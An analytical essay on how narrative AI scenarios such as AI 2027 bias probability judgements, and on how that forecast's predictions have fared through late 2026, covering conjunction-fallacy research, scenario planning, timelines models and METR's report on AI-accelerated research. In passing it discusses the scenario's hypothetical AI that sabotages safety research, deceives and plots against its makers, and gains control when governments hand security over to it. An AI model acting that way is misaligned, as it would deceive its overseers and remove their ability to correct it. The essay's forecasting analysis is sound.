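Much of the error seems to come from the causal link. In another problem, 58 per cent of 115 students thought a man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the heart attack and the age belonged to two unrelated men, the error rate dropped to 29 per cent. A narrative scenario is a chain of causal links, so this bias should be strongest for that kind of text.

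Adding a motive can also make an act seem more probable. Students read about a Mr P., a secretive importer under police investigation, and ranked the things the police might conclude. In one group, 23 per cent ranked the statement that he had killed an employee above his being a drug addict. In another, the statement added that he did it "to prevent him from talking to the police", and 50 per cent ranked it above his being a drug addict. Tversky and Kahneman found that an added motive has this effect when it explains the act, seems fairly likely in itself and isn't something the reader would have thought of anyway. They suspect the oil result was weaker because anyone picturing a collapse in oil consumption already has a price rise in mind.

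### Is it always a mistake?

Tversky and Kahneman found that people gave "feminist bank teller" a more probable average rank than "bank teller" even when each person saw only one of the two statements. Ranks ran from 1 (most probable) to 5, with averages of 3.3 for the feminist bank teller and 4.4 for the bank teller. *Debating the conjunction fallacy*, by the economist Jason Collins, reproduces a reply that uses this result to answer the standard objection to the Linda problem, which is that people read "bank teller" as "bank teller who isn't a feminist". People who saw only one statement had no contrast to prompt that misreading.

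Later work still finds the effect, but it looks less universal. A pre-registered replication with 1,032 participants found it again for Linda but not for a second character, James. Collins's *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* recounts how the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued that the fallacy disappears when researchers ask about frequencies, such as how many out of a hundred women like Linda are bank tellers. Tversky and Kahneman had themselves found that some ways of asking reduce the error. But these disputes are mostly about character sketches, and frequency questions are awkward to apply to a story about the late 2020s, which will happen only once.

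The Istanbul experiment is open to a different defence. The forecasters who read about Poland had been given an idea that the others may have lacked. Perhaps the first group simply hadn't thought of an invasion, and would have raised its estimate for a suspension if someone had mentioned one. In that case the mistake was a lack of imagination in the first group, and the second group's higher number may have been the better one. The two averages can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which group was further off. (Neither event happened in 1983, which is hardly surprising at those odds.)

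A reader of *AI 2027* who had never considered that an AI might sabotage safety research, and who then gives more weight to losing control of AI, has reasoned soundly. The same reader commits the fallacy if they think this particular route to losing control is more likely than losing control by any route. In *A Better Crystal Ball*, Scoblic and Tetlock (2020) give the example of strategists who might think a war with China over a clash in the Taiwan Strait is more likely than a war with China from any cause. Readers can check themselves for this error by comparing the two claims side by side, which the forecasters in Istanbul had no chance to do.

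Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome was feasible, but could badly mislead anyone who used them as the main way to estimate probabilities. They also thought scenarios can make a plan seem more likely to succeed than to fail when the two are equally probable. This is because a plan succeeds through one sequence of likely steps, which is easy to narrate, but can fail in many ways that are each unlikely.

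The conditional forecast in *AI 2040: Plan A* follows a single history in which governments sign a deal and it succeeds. Even after they signed, the deal could fail through a hidden data centre, a hostile president, a coup or a quarrel nobody has foreseen. A single successful history can't give each of these its proper weight. Anyone who tests a policy by trying to write a story in which it works has the same problem.

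### Picturing the future

People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, called this the availability heuristic. It usually works, because common things are easier to recall. But nobody can recall an intelligence explosion, so people have to imagine one. In *The simulation heuristic*, Kahneman and Tversky (1982) proposed that people judge the probability of such events by running a sort of mental model forward. If the model reaches the outcome easily, the outcome seems likely.

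Early experiments fit this idea. Before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group then gave the candidate it had imagined a better chance than the other group did, although neither had learned anything about the election.

Imagining an event doesn't always make it seem more likely, though, because the effect depends on how easy the event is to picture. In 1985, Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues told students about an invented disease. Some read about symptoms that are easy to picture, such as headaches and aching muscles, and others read about obscure ones, such as an inflamed liver. Students who tried to imagine the obscure symptoms thought they were less likely to catch the disease than students who had only read about them. Alexander's livelier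 rewrite of *AI 2027* can therefore make its future seem more probable without changing the argument.

### What scenarios did to Tetlock's experts

Philip Tetlock spent almost twenty years collecting and scoring experts' predictions about politics and economics. He divided the experts into "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, and "foxes", who combine many smaller ideas and distrust grand theories. Foxes were the better forecasters. But they did badly when Tetlock had them imagine a wide range of detailed futures, a technique that consultants sell as a cure for overconfidence.

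In one exercise, around the time of a referendum on Quebec's independence, experts gave probabilities for whether Canada would break up. At first these added up to 1, as they should. Tetlock then split the outcomes into many more specific ones, combining election results, referendum results, economic downturns and levels of bitterness. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the probabilities then added up to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 for the foxes.

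Scaling the probabilities back down until they add up to 100 per cent doesn't undo the distortion. In an invented example, an expert starts with an 80 per cent chance that Canada stays together and a 20 per cent chance that it breaks up. After picturing six kinds of break-up at 10 per cent each, the expert raises the chance of a break-up to 60 per cent and also raises the chance of staying together to 98 per cent. Dividing both by 1.58 corrects the total but leaves the break-up at 38 per cent, nearly double the original figure. In the real exercise, the foxes' adjusted forecasts were no more accurate than the hedgehogs'.

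The economist Bryan Caplan notes on Econlib (2006) that the exercise raised the experts' probabilities for things that never happened. It affected foxes who specialized in the subject most. Hedgehogs were less affected because they tend to scoff at odd hypotheticals. If this carries over to AI, *AI 2027* is most likely to mislead well-informed, open-minded readers, and it will have little effect on the people who need more imagination.

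Scenario work needn't have this effect if people check that their probabilities are consistent. In a later forecasting tournament, Tetlock's team gave some volunteers a short course in scenario development and others one in probabilistic reasoning. The scenario course taught people to question assumptions, consider best and worst cases, and make sure the probabilities of all the options added up to 100 per cent. In *Better forecasting*, Collins describes the training as a rare case in which teaching people about their biases improved their judgement.

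### Several stories at once

Planners have long had their own remedy, which is to always write more than one scenario. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) traces the standard method to Herman Kahn and to Pierre Wack, who worked at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell in the 1970s. Before the oil shock of late 1973, Wack's managers expected oil to stay cheap and plentiful. His team gave them scenarios in which exporting countries held oil back and the price jumped, but it also wrote out the future the managers expected. Writing it out showed that it required three very unlikely things to happen at once, one of which was that countries already earning more than they could spend would keep pumping as much oil as their customers wanted.

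Each added claim can make a story less probable, and Wack used this point against the comfortable view that things will carry on as they are. That view sounds like one simple claim, but it can combine many claims that nobody has written down. Defenders of *AI 2027* could fairly ask sceptics to write out the future they expect in as much detail.

But Shell is only one success, and firms whose scenarios missed everything have less reason to talk about them. A set of scenarios also can't help people who refuse to consider some of them. Chermack and colleagues report that NASA's Johnson Space Center asked for a twenty-year strategy in 2005. A team from outside the leadership wrote three futures, including one in which the centre would bring together the work of commercial and foreign partners. Many leaders thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic, and in 2006 they rejected the outward-looking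 futures and wrote more familiar ones. SpaceX flew NASA astronauts to the space station in 2020. By then the rejected idea had nonetheless influenced the centre's partnerships.

To build its five AI futures, the Centre for Future Generations began with 25 factors that could change major decisions and reduced them to nine that were reasonably independent of one another. It turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI agents can speed up AI research at least threefold, or whether the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. The nine questions have 2⁹, or 512, possible combinations of answers.

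The team then threw out combinations that were inconsistent, implausible or of little use to policymakers. For example, it dropped an arms race without automated AI research because governments would have less to race for. It grouped the rest into about ten storylines and revised them with the help of 20 outside experts, including Kokotajlo. This produced five scenarios with two endings each. The plateau scenario can end in a "Bright Winter" or, if widely available models fuel a wave of cyberattacks, in "Decentralised Mayhem".

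A reader who sees both endings is less likely to mistake either for the future. But the number of stories of each kind doesn't indicate how likely that kind is. The team left out futures in which powerful AI models are freely available and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It didn't consider such futures unlikely, but thought the ones with misuse were more relevant to policy. That is a sensible way to choose what governments should prepare for, but anyone who measures danger by counting the disasters in the set will overestimate it. The team considered giving the scenarios likelihoods but decided against it because it preferred to have policymakers think about each one on its own terms.

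### The Brookings objection

In *The Rise of the Futurists*, a Brookings Institution paper, Montgomery and Nelson (2020) worry about officials who face new technologies such as AI, can't estimate the odds, and turn to writers of fictional scenarios. These officials replace probabilistic thinking with what the sociologist Lee Clarke calls possibilistic thinking, in which they consider how bad an event would be but not how likely it is.

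Readers who are meant to set probability aside still judge how likely each scenario is, based on how vivid, familiar and frightening it is. Officials may anchor on one scenario even when they have several. The more events a scenario contains, the more likely it may seem. When an agency commissions stories about a particular threat, the threat then seems more probable because so many people have spent time on it.

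In 1960, 90 per cent of the nuclear-war scenarios at RAND assumed a surprise attack on the United States, although such an attack was very unlikely. The scenarios made it seem more probable than it was, and planning for it meant keeping missiles ready to launch within minutes, which made an accidental war more likely.

But Montgomery and Nelson still want officials to use scenarios. Ordinary risk analysis has the opposite fault of rounding small probabilities down to zero. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American agencies had warnings that terrorists might use aircraft as weapons and did nothing, because the plot seemed so unlikely. Earlier that year, Dark Winter, a role-play of a smallpox attack, had shown that hospitals had no spare capacity for a sudden rush of patients, which is worth knowing regardless of how likely a smallpox attack is.

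Their advice is to use varied scenarios, include some dull ones, and rewrite the future as little as possible. The last recommendation is hard to apply to AI. One assumption they would exclude is that humanity will soon reach the "singularity", a point at which technological progress runs away from human control. This rules out the later chapters of *AI 2027* without estimating their probability, which is very close to the rounding down they warn about. A better rule would let scenario writers make large changes but require them to say how likely they think those changes are.

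*AI 2027* gives some indication of how likely its events are. It has a published model of when each capability would arrive, and it says that confidence in its forecasts drops after 2026. The Brookings objection applies more directly to sets of scenarios without likelihoods. Giving numbers doesn't guarantee good judgement, though. Montgomery and Nelson quote Yudkowsky's admission that he once gave a 90 per cent chance to human-level AI arriving between 2005 and 2025, and that he could no longer say where he had got the figures.

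### Questions that events can answer

Scoblic and Tetlock think scenario planners and forecasters each have half of what a government needs. A set of scenarios can be too broad to act on. They mention a RAND report on China's next thirty years whose four scenarios, a triumphant, an ascendant, a stagnant and an imploding China, cover nearly every possible outcome. Forecasts can be too narrow. A good forecaster can estimate the probability that a skirmish in the South China Sea will kill at least two Americans by December, but an official wants to know how threatening China will be in twenty years. When predicting three to five years ahead, even the best forecasters do little better than guessing.

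They propose keeping the long-range scenarios and attaching a cluster of short-range questions to each. Every question has to pass the "clairvoyance test", which means that someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it meant. "Will I fall in love?" fails, while "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" passes. For the triumphant China scenario, they suggest asking whether China will control a certain disputed island by the end of 2020, whether its economy will grow by more than 10 per cent in 2023, and when its state television will have a bigger African audience than Voice of America. No single answer would settle much, but if forecasts on all these questions moved in the same direction, the United States would have reason to reconsider its strategy before the events occurred.

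A question is useful only if the scenarios imply different answers to it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a scenario has a 10 per cent chance of being roughly right. Some event is 60 per cent likely if it is right and 20 per cent likely if it isn't. If the event happens, then

P(scenario if event) = (0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.25

If the event had been 60 per cent likely whether or not the scenario was true, the scenario would have stayed at 10 per cent, however exciting the news. Plenty of less dramatic futures also contain better AI models, so the release of a new one does not prove that *AI 2027* is coming true, though some readers take it as proof. Scoblic and Tetlock recommend including questions whose answers could count against a scenario, because people who have pictured a future tend to notice signs of it everywhere.

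Organizations have started to try this. *Future Indices*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, adopted a simplified version for the center's forecasting platform, Foretell. More recently, *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, by Anca Agachi, Miriam Pasternak Jørgensen and Molly Hickman of RAND and the forecasting site Metaculus, set out a fuller procedure, which it calls exploratory. A team writes scenarios, breaks them down into driving forces and observable signals, and turns the signals into questions. The team keeps the questions whose answers would be most useful, and revises the scenarios when an answer is surprising.

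Some of the Centre for Future Generations' nine questions would need only a deadline to pass the clairvoyance test. One is whether anyone has published the weights of a model trained with more than 10²⁷ calculations. Others would fail, such as whether anyone knows a method that "robustly" aligns AI systems too capable for humans to check. In the later chapters of *AI 2027*, the decisive events happen in secret inside one company, so outsiders might be unable to answer even a clear question about whether Agent-4 is deceiving its makers.

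The Centre for Future Generations attached two measurable quantities to its scenarios, the computing power used in each year's largest training run and the automation of AI research. It measured the second with RE-Bench, a test from the evaluation group METR that compares AI systems with human experts on seven machine-learning research tasks. The best score in 2024 was 0.75, and a score of 1 matches a strong expert solution. When the team wrote its scenarios, the median Metaculus forecast for the end of 2025 was 1.21. The team used that figure in its takeoff scenario and similar figures in its other fast-progress scenarios, but assumed much smaller gains in the slow ones. The forecast was therefore some evidence against a plateau, but very little evidence about whether fast progress would lead to a treaty, an arms race or a loss of control.

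## AI 2027 judged as a forecast

By late 2026, the first twenty months of *AI 2027* could be compared with what had happened. Kokotajlo and his colleagues had invited this test and have assessed their own predictions several times. They first found that AI was progressing more slowly than the scenario predicted, then decided in November 2026 that it might have moved ahead of the scenario, mostly because of one report about one company.

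### How to grade a story

In February 2026, Eli Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) went through the early chapters line by line in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. In the story's mid-2025, companies advertise AI agents as assistants that can order a burrito on DoorDash, but few people end up using them. In July 2025, OpenAI launched an agent with an animation of it booking a trip on Expedia, and it struggled to find users. The story was right about how companies would sell agents and how little people would use them. Much of a narrative scenario is decoration rather than prediction, including details like the burrito and the name OpenBrain, and a fair grader ignores it.

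The claims left after this sorting usually have a direction and a date, which need to be graded separately. AI 2027 has the leading company worth $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI reached that value in October, so the claim was right about direction but four months late. Grading only whether each claim was true on its due date would treat this delay the same as a fall in OpenAI's value.

Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated a pace for each measurable claim in AI 2027. At a pace of 1, events happen on the scenario's schedule. At 0.75, an event predicted to take twelve months takes sixteen. The drawback is that this method counts almost every miss as a delay. If AI progress stopped for good, the estimated pace would fall a little each month, but the method would never show that the scenario was wrong. It also helps to check claims that extra time wouldn't make true, such as how the leading companies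 compare with one another.

### The most likely year and the middle year

The title has probably caused more confusion than anything in the text. Suppose a forecaster gives these invented chances that superhuman AI will arrive in each year:

| Year | Chance of arrival that year | Chance of arrival by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 18% | 23% |
| 2028 | 14% | 37% |
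| 2029 | 10% | 47% |
| 2030 | 8% | 55% |

The other 45 per cent covers everything after 2030, including never, and no later year gets more than 8 per cent. The most likely single year (the mode) is 2027. The median is 2030, the year when the running total passes 50 per cent. This forecaster could honestly set a story in 2027 and still think there was a 77 per cent chance that 2027 would end without superhuman AI.

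Kokotajlo and colleagues were in a similar but milder position. On 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication, they added a note to the front page "to prevent misunderstandings". They wrote that they don't know exactly when anyone will build AGI (artificial general intelligence, by which they mean AI at least as good as top experts at nearly all mental work). When they published, they thought 2027 was the most likely year, and their medians were somewhat later. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland adds that the story's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing, before that median moved later.

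The way AI 2027 was written may also have made its dates earlier. Suppose a story has six stages, each with a 60 per cent chance of taking three months and a 40 per cent chance of taking a year. A writer who always picks the likelier option ends up with a story that lasts eighteen months. But the chance that all six stages go that quickly is 0.6⁶, or about 5 per cent. The most likely number of slow stages is two, which makes the most likely total 36 months.

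### The model behind the date

One supplement to *AI 2027* forecasts when a superhuman coder will arrive. This is roughly an AI that can do an AI researcher's programming thirty times as fast and at a thirtieth of the cost. One of the supplement's two methods uses time horizons, a measure from METR. An AI has an 80 per cent time horizon of one hour if it succeeds at 80 per cent of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

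The forecasters started from a horizon of fifteen minutes in 2025 and a doubling time of 4.5 months. They gave about a 40 per cent probability to steady doubling and about the same to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last.

In mid-2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the model and its code. The main target was the superexponential curve, on which the time needed for n doublings is

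months = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 45 months. The curve therefore reaches infinitely long tasks in under four years, whatever length it starts from. The two main forecasters, Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, disagreed about how long a horizon a superhuman coder needs. Before the model adds any speed-up from AI doing research, the two curves give these waiting times:

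| Horizon required | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work (Jurkovic) | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years of work (Lifland) | 73 months | 37 months |
| Infinite | Never | 45 months |

Lifland's requirement is eighty times as demanding as Jurkovic's, yet on the second curve it adds only about eight months. When a Reddit user started the simulation from fifteen nanoseconds instead of fifteen minutes, the median arrival date moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still mid-2026.

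It is reasonable to expect some upward bend, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has no finite horizon, so the curve has to shoot up eventually. But the forecast's timing depends largely on the 10 per cent figure, and the forecasters gave little reason for it and attached no uncertainty to it. They argued that companies now release models sooner after training them, but this weakens their case, because it makes progress look faster from outside than it is.

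Lifland checked the critique for errors before it was published, and agreed to drop that argument and make several other changes. His revised model of June 2025 let the 10 per cent vary, though titotal thought most of the objections still applied. The team also found a mistake in a graph it had shared. The progress METR measured in 2025 was about as fast as the model's actual path for a 2027 arrival, but only two-thirds as fast as the line on the graph.

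Most of the evidence suggests that the dates in AI 2027's story did not come from its model, though many readers must have assumed they did, since the website advertises "a research-backed AI scenario forecast". The story's timeline matched what Kokotajlo already believed. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) report in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the old model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, while the story has one in March 2027. Lifland's own median was 2030 because he didn't fully trust the model. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-wrote the supplement, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the other forecasters did.

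The critique therefore undermines the way the forecast was promoted more than the date itself. Readers persuaded by the graphs should have become less confident in the date. But the date rested on the judgement of a few well-informed people, and the model's flaws don't show that they judged badly.

### Missing probabilities and idle defenders

Gary Marcus objected that AI 2027 doesn't give probabilities for the many steps in its story. The supplement does give a range of dates for the superhuman coder, but the objection is fair for nearly every other step. Readers don't learn how likely the team thought it was that Chinese spies would steal Agent-2, or that the White House would put its own people into the company.

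The gap affects how to grade the forecast as well as how much to believe it. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasts, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. If nobody steals a model, a forecaster who gave theft a 90 per cent chance gets a penalty of 0.81, and one who gave it 30 per cent gets only 0.09. The story doesn't show whether its writers' own estimate was closer to 90 per cent or 30 per cent.

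Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, criticises the scenario's race ending rather than its dates. He argues that the leading AI gains godlike powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. In the story, medicine has cured cancer and ageing by 2029, yet in 2030 a dozen engineered diseases spread unnoticed through the world's cities, as if defences such as air filters had not improved.

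Buterin estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, quick warning of infection by 3, and even a modest boost to people's immune systems by 1.5. Together these would cut it by a factor of 18, which he thinks would stop every existing airborne disease, including measles. He reasons that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second strongest should be able to install the sensors and lamps these defences need. He makes similar arguments about hacking, where defenders could use AI to find their own bugs before release, and about manipulation, where people could use their own AI to check what the stronger one tells them. The defences needn't be perfect, because a good chance that an attack would partly fail might deter an AI that already holds a powerful position.

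Buterin admits that this depends on three conditions. The leading AI must not control all the local authorities in charge of physical security, be able to hack everyone's defences at once, or have persuaded people that they don't need any. In the race ending, all three conditions more or less fail, because both governments trust the AI and hand over their security to it. That ending requires the same surrender nearly everywhere, though, and Buterin is right that AI 2027 treats it as almost automatic.

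His objection also matters for policy, because if rivals and defenders can keep up, concentrating computing power in one trusted company, as the President does in the slowdown ending, removes a protection. The evidence so far slightly supports his objection. In the story, the leading American company is three to nine months ahead of its domestic rivals, while in February 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated the real lead at zero to two months.

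### How the predictions stood by August 2026

Lifland and Kokotajlo's first grading found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. They averaged by category because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power. Across the individual predictions, the mean was 75 per cent and the median was 84 per cent. A note in July raised the estimate to about 75 per cent, and the August update gave a range of 70 to 90 per cent.

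The AI Futures Project's two gradings include these results:

| In the story | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, by mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5% |
| The leading company has annualized revenue of $18 billion in late 2025 | OpenAI had about $20 billion |
| AI automates much of coding in early 2026 | The team judged this "very on-point" |
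| China centralizes its AI research in mid-2026 | No sign of it by August |
| The best Chinese models are about six months behind | About seven months |
| The leading company can keep out criminal hacking groups and disloyal staff | The team thought neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could |

The benchmark result is worse than it looks because the best score was already 72 per cent when the team wrote the story, so AI gained only 2.5 of the predicted 13 points. But coding agents sold much better than that small gain would suggest. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was bringing in more than $500 million a year by September 2025 and more than $2.5 billion a year by early February, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In the story, the leading company's revenue reaches $55 billion a year by the end of 2026, and by the middle of that year real revenue was ahead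 of that path.

The team called its forecast of public attention to AI its biggest error. The survey it had chosen showed no progress, although the team suspects it picked a poor measure. It also did badly on how much AI was speeding up AI research, but that result is harder to interpret because its starting estimate was too high. A METR experiment published after the story found that experienced programmers took longer on their tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. The AI Futures Project then lowered its estimate for early 2025, so the real speed-up at the end of the year was about what the team had originally assumed for the start.

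Forecasters can be generous when they grade themselves, but outside assessments of AI 2027 have been more favorable than its forecasters' own. In September 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027* found that events were only about a month behind the scenario, though it acknowledged that the predictions it checked were the easiest to verify.

A forecast should also be compared with other forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored several groups' forecasts against the previous eighteen months of AI progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. *AI 2027* also overestimated progress, which by Todd's account was the better way to err.

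### The dates move out and back

The forecasters behind AI 2027 kept changing their dates, though the scenario itself stayed the same. In January 2026 several news articles reported that the forecasters now expected the crucial events later. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, replied that their views had shifted gradually. Their public model had shown Lifland's settings first, which give later dates than Kokotajlo's. Readers found this confusing, so they changed the model to show Kokotajlo's settings first.

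The revisions use different milestones. An automated coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A superhuman AI researcher is a stronger system, so capable that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
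|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | About the end of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

In April the main reasons were faster growth in METR's time horizons and the quality of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In August the team added two other ways of predicting when the automated coder would arrive, one based on company revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up programmers, and was encouraged when all three methods gave similar dates. Less than three months later, the team decided that all three dates were probably too late.

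### The report from inside Anthropic

Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and published their findings on 5 November 2026. They estimated that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's own index of test scores. They guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. On that guess, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and would alone have made progress about 1.7 times as fast as before.

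Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given it less than a 4 per cent chance. All of them now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They wrote the update quickly and couldn't settle on why their model had been wrong.

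The evidence for this is narrower than the headline suggests. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), notes that METR's result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old speed, depending on its assumptions about how hard the test questions were. The 80 per cent figure is openly a guess. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, calling it proprietary. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but found it hard to say exactly how much.

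AI-assisted research was one of AI 2027's worst categories in August and its best in November. Some of that change reflects real acceleration, but the rest probably comes from a change in measurement. The earlier grades relied on surveys and experiments with programmers, while the new one relies on test scores at a single company.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that test scores are a poor guide to how well AI does real work. Using data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, Naam finds that AI could handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI with an 80 per cent success rate, even after allowing for vague instructions and broken tools. A chart published with *AI 2027* projected that AI would by now manage tasks of several months. Naam calculates that the chart overestimates the length of real tasks AI can handle by a factor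 of more than 100, and that the gap is growing.

Some of that gap was expected. The *AI 2027* team knew that METR had timed programmers who didn't know the code, and that someone familiar with it might be up to ten times faster. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, at a 50 per cent success rate, AI's time horizon on typical tasks inside AI companies is only two or three times shorter than on METR's tests. On software tasks whose results are easy to check, the horizon is about twenty times longer. AI can therefore look superhuman or mediocre depending on the task, which a story that gives each system a single number leaves out.

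In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the new evidence points in the right direction but that some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, and complains that the companies had been describing this acceleration for months. If he is right, the forecasters were too slow to move their estimates back towards their own scenario.

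### What a good start is worth

On its record, the AI 2027 team deserves credit for taking fast progress seriously when most forecasters didn't. That record is much weaker evidence that the rest of the story will happen, because better coding agents and rising revenue also fit many less dramatic futures.

The METR report bears on a more important part of the forecast, AI speeding up AI research, because the whole plot depends on it. If METR's estimate is roughly right, this speedup has begun. But Agent-4 makes algorithmic progress about fifty times as fast as humans alone, and a pace of 1.7 times is very weak evidence about whether AI can reach fifty times. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic redacted that analysis too.

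The later chapters also depend on what governments do and what AI systems want, so someone could accept every technical date in *AI 2027* and still reject both endings. The team's political forecasts have been less accurate so far than its technical ones, since Beijing hadn't centralized its AI research by the predicted date. The team's mistake about security makes the plot more plausible, because real companies seem easier to steal from than the fictional OpenBrain. Sales figures and coding tests can't show whether a system like Agent-4 would plot against its makers.

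Waiting for the forecast dates to pass may not settle the matter either. In August the team clarified that its forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as technically feasible. If companies or governments slow it down, an uneventful 2027 won't show that those forecasts were wrong. Measurement is also getting more difficult, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

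## Writing a scenario to test a policy

Even a scenario with the wrong dates can show a government a flaw in its plan. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, an October 2025 blog post by the AI Futures Project, recommends using scenarios this way. The post, written while the group was working on Plan A, argues that many proposals for governing advanced AI fail when someone tries to write a plausible story in which the proposals make the world better. It calls this exercise scenario scrutiny.

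The writer assumes that a government adopts the policy, then writes what happens next, step by step. At each step, the writer checks whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that every government, company or other actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. If an actor could benefit from an obvious move, the writer has them make it or explains why they don't. At the end, the writer checks whether the policy still helped.

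A scenario might involve a treaty in which two countries promise to stop training stronger AI. In this example, with invented scores, a government gains 10 points from a secret project if nobody finds it and loses 30 if somebody does. A government can expect to gain from cheating if the chance of getting caught is below 25 per cent, because at 25 per cent the expected gain (0.75 × 10) equals the expected loss (0.25 × 30). If inspectors would miss more than three-quarters of secret projects, a story in which both countries comply is not an equilibrium, since each government would expect to do better by cheating.

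The group compares this to war planning. A general who proposes only to land everyone and head for the capital gives colleagues nothing specific to criticise. The plan needs to include which army will take which beach by which date, and how it will meet the expected counterattack.

### What the writing can expose

Some proposals are "applause lights", appeals to values that nobody opposes. For example, someone may call for democratic, multinational development of AGI without knowing who would vote or where the computers would be. Trying to write a story in which the proposal is carried out helps its author notice the missing details and fill them in.

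Other proposals, such as retraining workers, depend on a bad analogy. Governments retrained workers when earlier machines destroyed some jobs and created others. If AI can do all office work, the displaced workers have to move into manual jobs or jobs where customers want a human. The writer has to say how many such jobs there are, and how long it will take the automated researchers to build robots that can do the manual ones.

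A policy can also stop short of the hard decisions. Many people want America to beat China to AGI, but that goal doesn't settle what a president should do after getting there first. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, whom the AI Futures Project quotes, asks what America would do with a one-year lead. It could hack Chinese AI projects, seek approval for air strikes, sell China the technology, or just enjoy the economic growth until China caught up.

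Optimistic assumptions are harder to notice, particularly when a rival in the story fails to do something in its own interest. The group suggests checking for them by asking, for example, what would happen if alignment were much harder than expected, or if a chief executive secretly wanted to be a dictator.

The group admits that these examples are simplified, and it doesn't report how many real proposals it has tested. Gwern exposed the problem with the race by asking questions, without writing a story. Writing a story seems most useful when a plan has several parts that must happen in the right order.

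### The pause that needed missing technology

This happened to the team when it drafted Plan A. It wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had a superhuman coder. Then it noticed that a robust agreement would be much more difficult without technology for checking what the other side was doing, and that much of this technology didn't exist. The team added an "Operation Warp Speed for Verification" earlier in the story, named after the American programme that sped up Covid vaccines. It also changed its views on what governments should do first.

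Alexander estimates in *Introducing Plan A* that the technology would take one or two years to get ready. The deal in the scenario comes in 2029, so work would have to begin by 2027 or 2028. Putting dates in the scenario made this problem visible. Someone writing an essay in favour of a pause could easily miss it, because the essay needn't contain any dates.

It is the best example in the group's post because writing the story changed the writers' own advice. But others have reached the same advice differently. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (August 2026), Fist, Khan and colleagues also proposed speeding up verification technology. They were looking for measures that would have few downsides if the danger turned out to be small, and they weren't sure that slowing AI down would be worthwhile.

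The technology still isn't ready. One promising piece is FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and several partners that produces a mathematical proof that a particular AI model wrote a particular reply. Such proofs could help an inspector check that a data centre is running the model it declared, although they wouldn't show what its other chips were doing. They also add a large overhead, which Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) puts at about 72 times per GPU, compared with running the same model normally.

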